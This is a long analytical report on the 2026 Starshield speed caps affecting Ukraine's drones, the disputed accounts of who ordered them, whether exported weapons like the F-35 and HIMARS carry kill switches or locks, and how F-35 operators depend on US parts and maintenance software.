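In August 2024 the US Space Force awarded SpaceX a contract that gave 2,500 Starlink terminals already in Ukraine access to Starshield's encrypted signal, in addition to 500 that already had it. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024) describes Starshield as a classified signal carried over Starlink that is harder to hack or jam. These 3,000 terminals were about 1.5% of the estimated 200,000 in Ukraine in early 2026, and SpaceX's commercial terms still covered most of the others.

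In August 2025 the State Department approved a possible sale to Ukraine of more satellite service for its Starlink terminals, for up to $150 million. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's notice, *Ukraine* (2025), names Starlink Services as the main contractor, but the sale would go through the US government. Ukraine's current Starshield contract is also with Washington, and it expires in the middle of 2027. Denys Sienik, Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, said on 5 November 2026 that Kyiv urgently wanted to start talks on a new one, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026). The US can therefore put pressure on Ukraine by delaying a renewal or attaching conditions to it, even if it never changes a speed setting.

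These contracts moved authority to the US government, but SpaceX still runs the network. A Pentagon instruction takes effect only when someone at the company carries it out, and the company could in principle change a setting without being told to. The arrangement protected Ukraine from Musk's judgement for as long as the White House wanted Ukraine to have the service. The terms made public do not settle whether SpaceX may impose a speed limit on its own, and American officials and Musk have disagreed about this.

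### October to December 2026

Relations between Kyiv and Washington were already bad when the cap appeared. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, President Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated by continued strikes on Russian oil refineries. Trump blamed the strikes for fuel prices that were hurting his party before the November midterm elections. In the following days he called for Zelensky to leave office, and Zelensky criticised an American deal to let Russia sell diesel.

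The Starshield links began failing overnight into 14 October. According to Meduza's *'Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the U.S. government.'* (2026), Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, announced that evening that connections at up to 160 km/h were returning and thanked Musk. Ukraine resumed its refinery strikes the next day after a pause of several days, so the cap did not end the strikes, if that was its purpose.

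Full speed returned on 24 October. In *Ukraine's Ministry of Defence records the restoration of Starlink/Starshield speed* (2026), the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported stable links at speeds above 400 km/h. The minister, Yevhenii Khmara, credited Zelensky's "direct dialogue" at the highest level. Khmara had reason to give his president credit, but he evidently thought politics rather than a repair had ended the problem.

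The cap returned around 10 November. On 12 November Zelensky announced that Starshield was again cutting out above 161 km/h, along the whole front and over Russian-occupied territory, according to Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026). In *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (Ravid, 2026), a Ukrainian official said that "10% limitations" on the first day had become 50% on the second, and that all missions were failing by the third. That last claim cannot be literally true of every Starshield mission, since a drone flying below the cap should have kept its link. The gradual spread suggests that the change reached terminals in batches, though a software fault could also spread that way.

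The timing again led Kyiv to suspect pressure. American talks with Russia took place in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, and Witkoff and Kushner met President Putin at the Kremlin on the 12th. Senior Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that Washington might have slowed the service to gain leverage during the talks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. still claims ignorance on who limited Ukraine's access to Starshield* (2026). But meetings were so frequent that a fault could easily have coincided with one of them. The midterms were also over, so the earlier worry about fuel prices and votes was no longer an obvious motive.

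The cap remained in place after the talks. On 24 November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (2026) reported that Zelensky had told Bloomberg SpaceX was still restricting the service. On 2 December, Vivdych described a dispute that was no closer to being resolved.

### What the cap did to Ukraine's drones

For some missions, a speed limit is almost as disruptive as a complete shutdown. Ukrainian pilots use Starshield to strike depots, supply lines and command posts up to 200 km beyond the front, and the cap roughly halved the speed of some of their most-used drones, according to Cook. A 200 km flight takes 37.5 minutes at 320 km/h and 75 minutes at 160 km/h. At the lower speed, the drone spends twice as long within reach of Russian air defences, and its target has twice as long to leave. A truck driving at 50 km/h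 would travel about 31 km during the faster flight and more than 62 km during the slower one.

Interceptor drones lose more from the 160 km/h cap. A Russian jet-powered drone flying at 400 km/h gains 4 km every minute on a capped interceptor, which can never catch it from behind. The interceptor can still meet it from the front or side if its crew gets enough warning. If a crew learns of the drone when it is 40 km from the nearest point on its path, the crew has six minutes. In that time a capped interceptor can cover 16 km, while one flying at 400 km/h can cover 40 km, so Ukraine would need many more crews to guard the same stretch of front with capped interceptors. *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Russia's newer Geran-5 can fly at up to 600 km/h. At that speed, the crew would have four minutes and the capped interceptor could cover less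 than 11 km.

Zelensky blamed the cap for successful Russian strikes on electrical substations. The cap could have contributed, but Russia was also launching far more jet-powered drones, so more would have got through even without it. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, said Russia was on track to launch up to 6,500 in November, 12 times as many as in August. Interception rates from the weeks without a cap, between 24 October and about 10 November, would help separate the two causes, but Zelensky did not include them in his public statements.

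Soldiers' accounts vary widely. Some compared the October slowdown to a nuclear strike, according to Meduza. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said it had affected military operations only briefly and had hurt civilians more. Yehor, a soldier near Kupiansk, told Cook that the limits "can slow us down, make our work harder" and cost valuable time. These accounts are compatible if the main damage was to air defence. The Institute for the Study of War expected the cap to put more strain on fighter jets and shoulder-fired missiles, which would have to shoot down the drones that interceptors could no longer reach.

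### Conflicting accounts of the 2026 order

Anonymous sources disagree about who made the October decision. Three officials told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that it was made inside the White House. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* reports that Musk made it himself, citing people familiar with the matter. Named officials have mostly said who was not responsible. *Обмеження швидкості Starshield* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest from h.ua, includes their October denials. SpaceX called reports of the November cap "false", according to *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (Cook, 2026).

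| Who gave the account | Who restricted the service | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two US officials and a Western official, October (The Straits Times) | Someone inside the White House, whose message reached Defense Department leaders | Who decided, and who carried it out |
| A senior US official, October (The Straits Times) | Not Trump: "No such request was ever made by the president" | Whether anyone else in the White House made it |
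| Marco Rubio, secretary of state, 17 October (h.ua) | Not the White House; Ukraine's terminals had no access to the Starshield package at the time | Why they had no access |
| Pete Hegseth, defence secretary, 20 October (h.ua) | Not Washington; the provider may make such decisions under its terms | Whether SpaceX did so |
| Musk, 14 October (Meduza) | For Starshield, the US military and "ultimately POTUS", the president | Who gave SpaceX the instruction, if anyone did |
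| People familiar with the matter (CBS News) | Musk | Whether anyone in government asked him to |
| SpaceX, November (Cook) | Nobody; Ukraine's access had not changed | Why links failed above 161 km/h |
| Kyiv, October and November (The Straits Times, ABC News) | First the White House, then apparently SpaceX | What evidence changed its view |

The senior official denied only that Trump himself had made a request, and the White House did not answer when Reuters asked about other members of the administration. Hegseth went much further, saying that Washington had given no order, made no change to Starshield and cancelled nothing. Either the officials Reuters cited were wrong or Hegseth was, possibly because he did not know what had passed through his own department.

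Kyiv's account is inconsistent too. A senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that Kyiv phoned the White House, State Department and Pentagon on 14 and 15 October and learned that the White House had made the decision. Yet on 5 November Sienik said of Ukraine's enquiries, "Nobody provided answers." Perhaps someone had told Kyiv informally who was responsible but not why, and no one would confirm it officially. By mid-November Zelensky was saying that SpaceX appeared to have imposed the limits, despite Rubio's earlier assurance that the government had more control over Starshield, according to ABC News' *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine's energy defenses* (2026).

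Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as Starshield. Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian defence adviser, called Musk's complaint about lethal attacks using civilian Starlink "very strange", because Ukraine could not use that service for strikes beyond the immediate front. But since Starshield access could be a permission added to an ordinary terminal, the two men may have meant the same equipment. If someone had withdrawn that permission, Musk could say he had limited only Starlink, Kyiv could say it had lost Starshield, and Rubio would have been correct that the terminals lacked the Starshield package.

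This is speculation, and it leaves the main question open, because someone would still have had to withdraw the entitlement. It also fits badly with other evidence. Officials cited by Reuters described a message specifically about the Starshield service. When Fedorov asked Musk to lift Starshield's speed limit, Musk replied that the limit was up to the government and did not say that the terminals were on another service.

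A technical fault is the least likely explanation for October, because service was normal elsewhere in Europe and the restriction matched the 100 mph limit on ordinary mobile plans. An error or a lapsed entitlement could have accidentally returned military accounts to that limit, but two such accidents in a month, in the same country, are harder to believe. SpaceX's public denial of any change in November is also hard to reconcile with Zelensky's account that the company cited a technical issue to Kyiv.

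For October, the White House account has the most support. It comes from officials of more than one government, it matches what a Ukrainian official says Washington told Kyiv, and the senior official's denial does not contradict it. Musk's statement also agrees with it, though he had an obvious interest in blaming someone else. The support is thin, since the Western official had only been briefed and may have been repeating what the Americans said. CBS News' sources could also be describing a later step in the same decision, if someone in the White House asked for the restriction and Musk agreed. The evidence for November is weaker still. The repeated threshold suggests a deliberate limit, but no official is reported to have described an order, even anonymously.

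On 25 November Sienik called the situation "a vicious circle", in which no one involved could say who had made the decision. Records could show who made it. SpaceX should have a log of changes to the accounts or to the rules for Ukraine, and the Defense Department should have the message that officials described to Reuters. A group of Democrats in Congress wrote to Musk about the restrictions in October. Shaheen, who had asked in 2023 why Musk and not an official was deciding, protested again on 12 November, this time with the Republican senator Thom Tillis. Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterms, so from January 2027 Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena both sets of records.

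## What a remote kill switch would need, and whether exported weapons have one

SpaceX could slow Ukraine's drones without adding anything to them, because a drone flown over Starshield needs the network for as long as its pilot controls it. Marinero argued in *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (October 2026) that the caps held a lesson for F-35 owners, since an outside authority had throttled a weapon without touching it. The comparison is limited because a fighter or a rocket launcher can complete a mission without contacting its maker. Anyone who wanted to disable one remotely and at once would have to build the means into it before delivery. No public evidence shows that any exported weapon contains such a switch, but the United States has reportedly altered at least one type of launcher so that its new owner could not fire certain missiles.

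### The parts of a remote switch

A remote switch needs a receiver that can pick up the order wherever the weapon is. Modern fighters carry several radios that might work. *Der Kampfjet ist Teil eines elektronischen Gesamtsystems* (Häsler and Mäder, 2021), a guide to fighter electronics in the Swiss newspaper NZZ, describes Link 16, the NATO data link through which a control centre sends a jet tactical information and some written commands. The commands appear on the pilot's display, and the link cannot steer the aircraft. A hidden order could in principle travel over the same link, but it would fail if the jet were switched off or parked inside a mountain, or if somebody were jamming the signal.

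The weapon also has to reject forged orders, usually by checking a digital signature. The maker keeps a secret key and uses it to compute the signature, a short code, from each order. The weapon stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them, so an enemy who captured the weapon and read its memory still could not sign an order. Each order must also include a counter and the identity of the target weapon, or the enemy could record a genuine order and send it again. Some designs use one shared secret for both signing and checking, so a single captured weapon could expose every other weapon with the same secret.

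Once the weapon accepts the order, its software has to disable something essential, such as engine start or weapon release. Häsler and Mäder explain that a fighter's electronics are divided into separate modules, which ideally exchange only limited data under supervision. They add that some systems monitor the jet's internal data traffic for anomalies. A radio may therefore have no path to the engine controls unless the designers create one. Stopping an engine in flight could kill an allied pilot, so a designer would more plausibly block the next start.

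### Why a maker might not want one

The hardest part is keeping enemies from finding and using the switch. Signatures prevent simple forgery, but they don't help if a spy steals the secret key, an insider misuses it, or a flaw in the receiver's software lets an attacker skip the check. Enemies would have decades to look for such a flaw, and military hardware sometimes goes missing. In September 2026, *F-35 Canopy And Weapons Bay Door Loss To China* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) examined the real possibility that China had obtained major F-35 components. A canopy and a door would reveal little about a hidden receiver, but a crashed jet might reveal a lot.

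A kill switch could also endanger the supplier state. The Swiss defence department wrote, in a statement that Lockheed Martin reposted as *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*, that Switzerland would receive jets of the same standard as all other customers and partners. If American jets run the same software, they would also contain any switch built into it, and an enemy who broke the switch's protection could ground them on the first day of a war. Washington could put the switch only in export versions, but it would then have to test and maintain those versions separately, and more people would know about the switch.

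A buyer who found a switch would probably tell other buyers. Even without proof of one, doubts about American reliability were hurting the F-35 in March 2025, when Portugal's defence minister questioned a planned purchase and Canada began reviewing its order for 88 jets. Both governments acted mainly for political reasons. But Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace consultant whom Neuman (2025) interviewed for the American broadcaster NPR, thought the kill-switch rumour probably showed a lack of trust even if it was a myth. A confirmed switch would do far more damage. A government might still accept that damage to put a switch in a weapon it feared would fall into hostile hands.

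### Locks that need no radio link

A maker can avoid some of these problems with a local lock, which is built into the weapon and works without an order. It checks a condition such as the date, the weapon's location or the presence of a key.

| Lock | What the weapon checks | What the supplier can still decide after delivery | How the user might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote order | A signed message | When to disable the weapon, if the message gets through | Switch off or shield the receiver |
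| Expiry date | Its clock | Whether to issue an extension | Set the clock back, if the design allows it |
| Place | Its navigation position | Nothing, unless an update changes the boundary | Feed the receiver false signals |
| Missing key | A code or a loaded key | Whether to supply the next key | Obtain the key or replace the electronics |

An enemy cannot trigger a local lock by imitating a radio command, but the supplier must decide in advance when the weapon should fail. An expiry date could disable an ally's weapons during a war if an extension did not arrive in time.

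Armed forces accept some locks of this sort. American nuclear weapons have permissive action links, which prevent a bomb from arming until someone enters the right code, and the government that owns the bombs also controls the codes. An export customer may have to get its keys from abroad. Switzerland receives its keys for Link 16, a secure data link, from the United States and would have done so even if it had bought a European fighter, according to Häsler and Mäder. It could have installed its own encryption, but that would have cost more and prevented it from exchanging data with neighbouring air forces. Without new keys a jet would lose the data link, but it could still fly and fight.

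### The F-35 allegation of March 2025

Claims that Washington could switch off foreign F-35s predate 2025, but they spread quickly in early March of that year, after the Trump administration suspended military aid to Ukraine. Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at the German arms company Hensoldt, told the newspaper Bild that the kill switch was "more than just a rumour". *Do US F-35 jets have a 'kill switch'?* (Watling, 2025) notes that he did not explain what he meant. SOFX, a military news site, quotes him adding that it would be "much easier to use the mission planning system" to keep the jets on the ground. That remark is about withholding support and is not evidence that a switch exists. Hensoldt makes radar for the Eurofighter, a European competitor of the F-35.

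Official denials followed. General Vansina of Belgium said on 5 March, "We have no indication that this is possible." Two days later the Swiss defence department said that neither "remote control" nor "blocking" of the jets was possible, for example by interfering with their electronics from outside. Lockheed Martin pointed to the Belgian and Swiss statements. Euronews' *Can the US turn off European weapons?* (2025) then quoted the Swiss text from Lockheed's website as if it were a separate denial by the company.

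Around 10 March, TWZ asked the F-35 Joint Program Office, the Pentagon office that manages the jet, how the United States could disconnect a country from the programme. The office replied with general assurances about partnership. It was not explicit until 18 March, when it said, "There is no kill switch."

### What the denials rest on

The Joint Program Office and Lockheed Martin should know whether the F-35 has a kill switch, but they would have reason to deny it either way. Belgium and Switzerland know less, and both governments had already chosen the jet and had to defend that choice. When Switzerland was comparing fighters in 2021, its procurement agency, armasuisse, studied the design of the systems, asked the manufacturers a detailed list of technical questions and looked at how they secured their supply chains. It did not ask for the complete human-readable source code or reverse-engineer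 the finished software to work out what it does. According to Häsler and Mäder, armasuisse considered both methods inefficient.

Häsler and Mäder concluded that fighters have no standing connection to their makers during a mission, and that crews carry mission and maintenance data to and from the aircraft on physical storage devices. The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025) adds that the F-35's logistics systems, ALIS and its successor ODIN, do not connect to the controls that operate the jet, so a country that lost access to them could still fly the jet. These facts make it unlikely that somebody in the United States could log in to a jet and shut it down, but they don't rule out a few hidden lines of code that wait for a particular message or date.

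Software updates are a more plausible way to introduce such code than a live connection. Switzerland's older F/A-18 fighters get an update every two to three years, though the central part of their flight control software changed only once in more than 20 years. Newer jets probably need updates more often. Häsler and Mäder warn that a saboteur could corrupt an update at the manufacturer or one of its suppliers, before the buyer can protect it. Switzerland could refuse updates, but it wants its jets to match those in the maker's country, partly to save money and partly because updates close security holes.

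Access to the source code would help a buyer look for a kill switch, but it would not be enough to rule one out. The F-35 runs on more than eight million lines of code. At 200 lines an hour, reading it all would take about 40,000 hours, or more than 20 years of work for one person. A team could manage that for a purchase worth billions, but a saboteur can disguise a switch as an ordinary programming mistake. The buyer would also have to confirm that the software in the jet came from the code its experts had read, and repeat the check after each update.

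Vansina's "no indication" is therefore about the most a buyer could honestly claim. Peter Merz, the outgoing head of the Swiss air force, went further and told a newspaper that "there is no switch that will put the F-35 out of action", according to Swissinfo. RUSI's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps* also treats the absence of a switch as fact, but calls this "only partial comfort" because Washington could still withhold spare parts. Mark Cazalet, editor-in-chief of European Security and Defence Magazine, was more cautious, telling Euronews that he had seen no hard evidence of a switch but that measures to block the software were "not outside the realm of possibility".

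The F-35 probably has no dedicated kill switch. Nobody has produced evidence of one, a switch could endanger America's own fleet, and Washington can already disable foreign jets more slowly by ending support. Because Washington has that option, denials that a switch exists are less reassuring. Cazalet thought it more useful to ask whether the United States could effectively prevent other countries from using their F-35s, and he answered "mostly yes".

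In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", TWZ reported. Jailbreaking a phone means defeating the checks that restrict it to software its maker has approved. A country that could do this to its own fighters might also be able to remove a lock. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be 'Jailbroken'* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify the claim, and Tuinman had reason to sound confident because the F-35 is the Netherlands' only fighter. In 2025 Cazalet had said that replacing American control of the software would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

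### The launchers sent to Ukraine

Evidence for a lock is better for HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had modified the launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 km. The rockets Ukraine was then firing reached about 70 km. Washington had sent no ATACMS, but eight other countries had the missile, and the modification would have stopped Ukraine from firing any it obtained from them. American officials wanted to reduce the risk of a wider war and worried that Ukraine might break its promise not to hit Russian territory with American weapons.

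How the lock worked is not public. TWZ's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* suggested that the launchers might have a reduced version of the software, without the functions needed to launch the missile. A physical obstruction would have been harder to arrange, because ATACMS comes in a sealed pod with the same outside dimensions as an ordinary rocket pod. TWZ also suggested a possible geofence that rejected target coordinates inside Russia, but it had no evidence for one. None of these methods would need a radio link. They would restrict the launcher from the day it arrived, whereas a kill switch would leave it fully usable until somebody sent the order.

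The report came from unnamed American officials, and nobody outside the government is known to have inspected a launcher. DW and Task & Purpose also carried the story, but both relied on the Journal. The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied it, declining to discuss how it configures equipment for partners. Ukraine began firing ATACMS in October 2023, so either the United States could undo the modification or Ukraine had launchers without it.

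A supplier can also impose limits openly. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, notes that President Trump has suggested selling allies only downgraded versions of new fighter jets. A buyer who knows the limits can at least plan around them or refuse the sale.

### Trains, farm machines and buses

The other well-known cases involve civilian machines, which outsiders can examine much more freely than weapons. In Poland, trains made by Newag failed after independent workshops serviced them, with cases going back to 2021, according to Hackaday (2023). The Lower Silesian Railway sent its Newag trains to SPS, a competing maintenance company, and they would not start afterwards. A working train that came to tow one of them away also stopped. With more than half of these trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable. Newag blamed a "safety system", but 20,000 pages of documentation did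 not mention one, according to RailTarget.

SPS faced contractual penalties for every day of delay, so it hired the hacker group Dragon Sector. The hackers extracted the trains' software and said they had found undocumented locking code. They said that in some trains the code compared the train's position with the coordinates of workshops owned by Newag's competitors, which would make it a local lock triggered by location. Newag denies blocking its trains, according to Railway Supply's *Hacker scandal involving Newag trains*. Newag sued SPS and the hackers for €1.37 million, alleging defamation and copyright infringement, while Polish prosecutors and the antitrust authority took up the case, according to Krechetov and Savenkova.

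If Dragon Sector is right, a manufacturer can hide a lock in an expensive machine and its customers may not notice for years. But hackers found the lock only because trains kept stopping in similar circumstances and the people responsible for the trains let them read the software. A lock set to trigger only in wartime would give no such warning in peacetime, and a buyer that let hackers into a fighter's computers might break its contract and American export law.

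CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of it went as far as Chechnya, where the thieves found that it had been locked remotely. A remote lock can therefore work against an occupying army, which is the best argument for putting one in weapons that an enemy might capture. But these machines had mobile connections for tracking and service, and their rightful owners wanted the lock to work. Soldiers who captured a weapon and suspected it had a similar lock could remove its antenna.

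In 2025, the Norwegian public transport operator Ruter checked, as a precaution, whether its electric buses could be disabled remotely. It tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain, which blocked external signals. The Yutong bus could receive software updates through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card, which gave the manufacturer access to the control system for the battery and power supply. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. Ruter concluded in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong could in theory stop its bus or make it inoperable, but did not report that Yutong had ever done so.

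Yutong replied that nobody could manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through its software systems, according to electrive. That does not address the battery and power supply, the route Ruter had identified. Yutong also said that it installs updates only with the operator's approval and that they do not affect the vehicle's controls, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. That statement contradicts Ruter more directly, but approval is a weak safeguard if the operator cannot tell what an update contains.

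The bus had most of the parts of a kill switch even though, as far as anyone knows, nobody had designed one. The SIM card provided a receiver, and the maintenance software could reach an essential system. Experts also found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong used, so the protection against outsiders was imperfect. The platform's provider has since fixed them. A weapon that accepts remote updates could have the same weakness, but the test doesn't show that fighter jets have it, because technicians usually load their software by hand.

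Ruter could also isolate the bus easily, because it had only one connection to the outside world, and began installing mechanisms to delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reached the vehicle. F-35 customers have much less freedom to take such steps, since American policy does not let most foreign operators run independent tests outside the United States.

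## How the F-35 depends on American parts and maintenance software

Foreign operators cannot do many F-35 repairs without American help, which gives the United States leverage over their jets even if none of them contains a kill switch. If an F-35 lands at a European base with a fault in a sealed electronic box, the squadron has to work out what has failed, order a replacement, fit it and send the broken box away for repair. Lockheed Martin or the US government controls something the squadron needs at almost every stage.

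### From the fault to the next flight

Mechanics diagnose faults with the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), the network of servers and software that manages F-35 maintenance, supplies and training. Each squadron has a set of servers that processes data from the jets to identify faults, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, from the fiscal 2024 annual report of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E, 2024). Because these servers are at the base, cutting the connection to America would not stop diagnosis at once. But Lockheed could withhold expert help, and some problems are hard to see without it. For example, only proprietary tools used by contractors' engineers can identify when a pilot has reset the jet's mission systems in flight, according to the same report.

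The mechanics also need technical data on how to do repairs, which vendors can withhold. Even the American armed forces lack some of it. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that American mechanics cannot repair significant corrosion without contractor support. High prices and slow negotiations with vendors have often kept the Pentagon from getting the data it wanted. A foreign air force that lost its contractors could probably repair even less.

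A squadron's order for a replacement part goes through a national hub to a central system at Lockheed's site in Fort Worth, Texas. This is the programme's only central system, and it connects to Lockheed's worldwide supply network. Anyone who blocked one country's hub from the central system could probably stop that country's orders without affecting other customers.

F-35 operators draw replacement parts from a shared global pool instead of owning their spares, as GAO explained in 2019. The programme decided in 2012 that the US government would hold title to any part not installed on an aircraft, so a spare stored in Europe can belong to Washington until a mechanic fits it. Washington could order contractors to stop shipping parts to a country, or it could move the country down the queue, which would attract less attention.

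The broken box then goes to an approved workshop, because export controls prevent the squadron from opening it. The repaired box returns to the pool, and another country may get it. A supplier could therefore accept a customer's broken box and send nothing back.

After fitting the replacement, the squadron records the work and decides whether the jet is fit to fly. It does not seem to need American permission. The Swiss defence department, quoted by TWZ, said Switzerland needs no consent to use its weapons in its own defence. But the squadron needs to know how much safe life a part has left, and DOT&E has found inaccurate and missing records of this in ALIS. If a supplier withheld a part's record, the squadron would have to ground the jet or risk flying it without knowing how much safe life the part had left.

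### Flying without ALIS

The clearest evidence on whether F-35s can fly without their maintenance servers comes from a test in August 2023. An American unit took its ALIS servers offline and maintained four F-35As for six flying days, using only the rugged laptops that mechanics plug into the aircraft. Copying the accumulated records back to the servers took another three flying days. The test was short by design, so the jets could probably have flown for longer. But the unit knew about the disconnection in advance and lost only its unclassified servers. Even so, its mechanics found Lockheed's instructions for working offline incomplete.

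Mechanics can read and add to a jet's maintenance records on the laptops, but the laptops lack much of the ALIS software and some of the data that maintenance requires. Without its servers, a squadron loses its normal means of analysing flight data, tracking the remaining life of engine parts, and calculating how far damage and repairs to the jet's skin have weakened its stealth. These losses need not ground a jet in the first week, but over several months mechanics would become less certain that its parts were safe and that it was still hard to detect.

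A supplier that wanted to cut off a customer would more likely block the connection above the squadron. The squadron would keep its servers but lose contact with the supply network and the usual source of new threat data. Testers did something similar in July and August 2024 by disconnecting squadron servers from the country hub. DOT&E was still analysing the results when it published that year's report.

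The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), which has faster hardware and cloud-based software that programmers can update more often. The hardware came first, and squadrons had received the first 14 sets by January 2022, according to the F-35 Joint Program Office. The office had originally expected to field the software in 2022 too, according to Inside Defense, but later planned releases every six months starting in summer 2025. In March 2026, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* still treated moving the ALIS software onto ODIN as a future step. Work on the transition under a further $47.6 million order was due to finish in December 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026).

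ODIN may make it easier to work offline, since the programme planned improvements for its second release. It will not end the dependence on the United States, because it keeps the same arrangement of squadron, country and central systems. Only Israel has negotiated the right to fly its jets outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software and do its heaviest maintenance independently, and even it needs parts from abroad.

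### Shortages with full support

F-35s run short of parts even when nobody is withholding them. In fiscal 2025 American F-35s were mission capable, or able to perform at least one of their assigned missions, 44% of the time, down from 67% in 2021. They were fully mission capable, or able to perform all of them, only 25% of the time. The F-35A, the air force version, was mission capable 38.6% of the time and fully mission capable 28.5% of the time, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*. Missing parts explain only some of the low readiness, as Air Force officials also blamed corrosion work and new jets delivered without working software. Rates for foreign fleets may differ.

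Lockheed's current maintenance contract pays the company bonuses even when many American jets lack parts. The bonuses depend on the share of those jets that cannot fully perform their missions for lack of parts, and the thresholds for payment run from 38% down to 24%. Even at 24%, about 190 of some 800 jets would be short of parts.

Money alone will not solve the problem quickly. In 2025 Lockheed found that suppliers had enough capacity for 95% of F-35 parts but too little for 48 others. GAO had already identified some of these, such as the canopy, as leading reasons why jets could not fly. The Pentagon estimates that making 80% of jets mission capable by 2030 will take an extra $13.7 billion through fiscal 2031, more than half of it for parts and repair materials. Officials expect readiness to get worse before it improves.

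The Pentagon also doesn't know where all its parts are. Losey's *New Report* (2026) puts the global pool at about 26 million parts worth roughly $31 billion, and officials think even that is an undercount. More than a million parts worth $85 million had gone missing by 2023, and the programme office still had not found them in March 2026. GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023) reports that the Pentagon had reviewed the circumstances of only 2% of those losses. About 17,000 other parts, worth $1.3 billion, do not appear in the Pentagon's property system. Cook's *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B* (2026) reports that these may be awaiting repair or travelling to and from workshops, and that the main contractors usually had their own records of them.

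Washington owns the spare parts, but its contractors often know more about where they are, so it would need their help to carry out a precise cut-off. Parts shortages would also make a quiet cut-off hard to prove. If an order took three months instead of one, the customer might suspect political pressure, but an ordinary shortage could equally explain the delay.

### A 40-aircraft fleet without new parts

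A simple calculation can suggest how quickly a fleet would decline without American parts, using these assumptions:

- An air force has 40 jets, and 18 of them (45%) are mission capable when the cut-off begins, which is close to the American rate. Jets leaving routine maintenance balance those entering it.
- Each flyable jet has an average of one failure every two months that grounds it until it gets a part the base cannot make or repair.
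- The air force has nine suitable spares.
- When these run out, mechanics can fix half of all failures by cannibalisation, which means taking parts from jets that are already grounded.

Nine of the 18 jets fail in the first month, and mechanics fix them all with the nine spares. In each later month, half of the flyable jets fail and mechanics fix only half of those, so the number of flyable jets falls by a quarter. That leaves 18 × 0.75², or about 10, after three months and 18 × 0.75⁵, or about 4, after six.

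| Case | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions above | 18 jets (45%) | 10 (25%) | 4 (11%) |
| Half as many failures | 18 (45%) | 16 (39%) | 11 (26%) |
| No suitable spares | 14 (34%) | 8 (19%) | 3 (8%) |
| No cannibalisation | 18 (45%) | 5 (11%) | 1 (1%) |

These results depend heavily on the failure rate, which is a guess. If failures depend on flying hours, an air force could halve the rate by flying each jet half as much. After six months it would have 11 flyable jets for a later battle instead of 4, but it would have flown about a third fewer hours in total.

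The calculation is probably too optimistic about cannibalisation. Grounded jets are most likely to already lack the parts that fail often, so mechanics would find fewer useful parts over time. They would also need to know the remaining life of each part they moved, which is harder without full ALIS records. A mission-capable jet may be able to perform only one type of mission. If the American ratio held, only about six of the ten jets left after three months could perform all their missions. However, an air force that expected a cut-off could build up more than nine spares, if the programme let it keep them.

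### Turkey's removal

Turkey, which bought the Russian S-400 air defence system, is the only country Washington has expelled from the F-35 programme. It formally received its first jet in Fort Worth in June 2018, but none of its jets had left for Turkey when Washington expelled it in 2019. Washington added sanctions in 2020 (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*).

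Turkey has found it difficult to rejoin the F-35 programme even with a sympathetic US president. In July 2026 Trump said he would lift the sanctions, and on 1 December he announced that Turkey had agreed to give up its S-400s and would get F-35s. *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s* (Satam, 2026) described this as a possible route back into the programme. But the State Department told TWZ that its position had not changed, because US law bars Turkey from acquiring the jets while it has the S-400. Hegseth said Washington would first need to verify that Turkey had transferred the systems, according to *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026). Turkey's defence minister reportedly wanted to settle the matter before 2027, but nobody had announced a recipient for the S-400s or a timetable.

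Turkey's expulsion from the F-35 programme weakens the argument that mutual dependence protects customers, since Turkish companies had been major suppliers of parts for years. But Turkey had no F-35 squadrons at home, so the case does not show whether Washington would be willing to cut off support for jets already in service. Cutting off support would weaken an ally's existing defences and alarm other operators, though officials could do it more quietly than they could expel a country.

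### Whether other dependencies matter more

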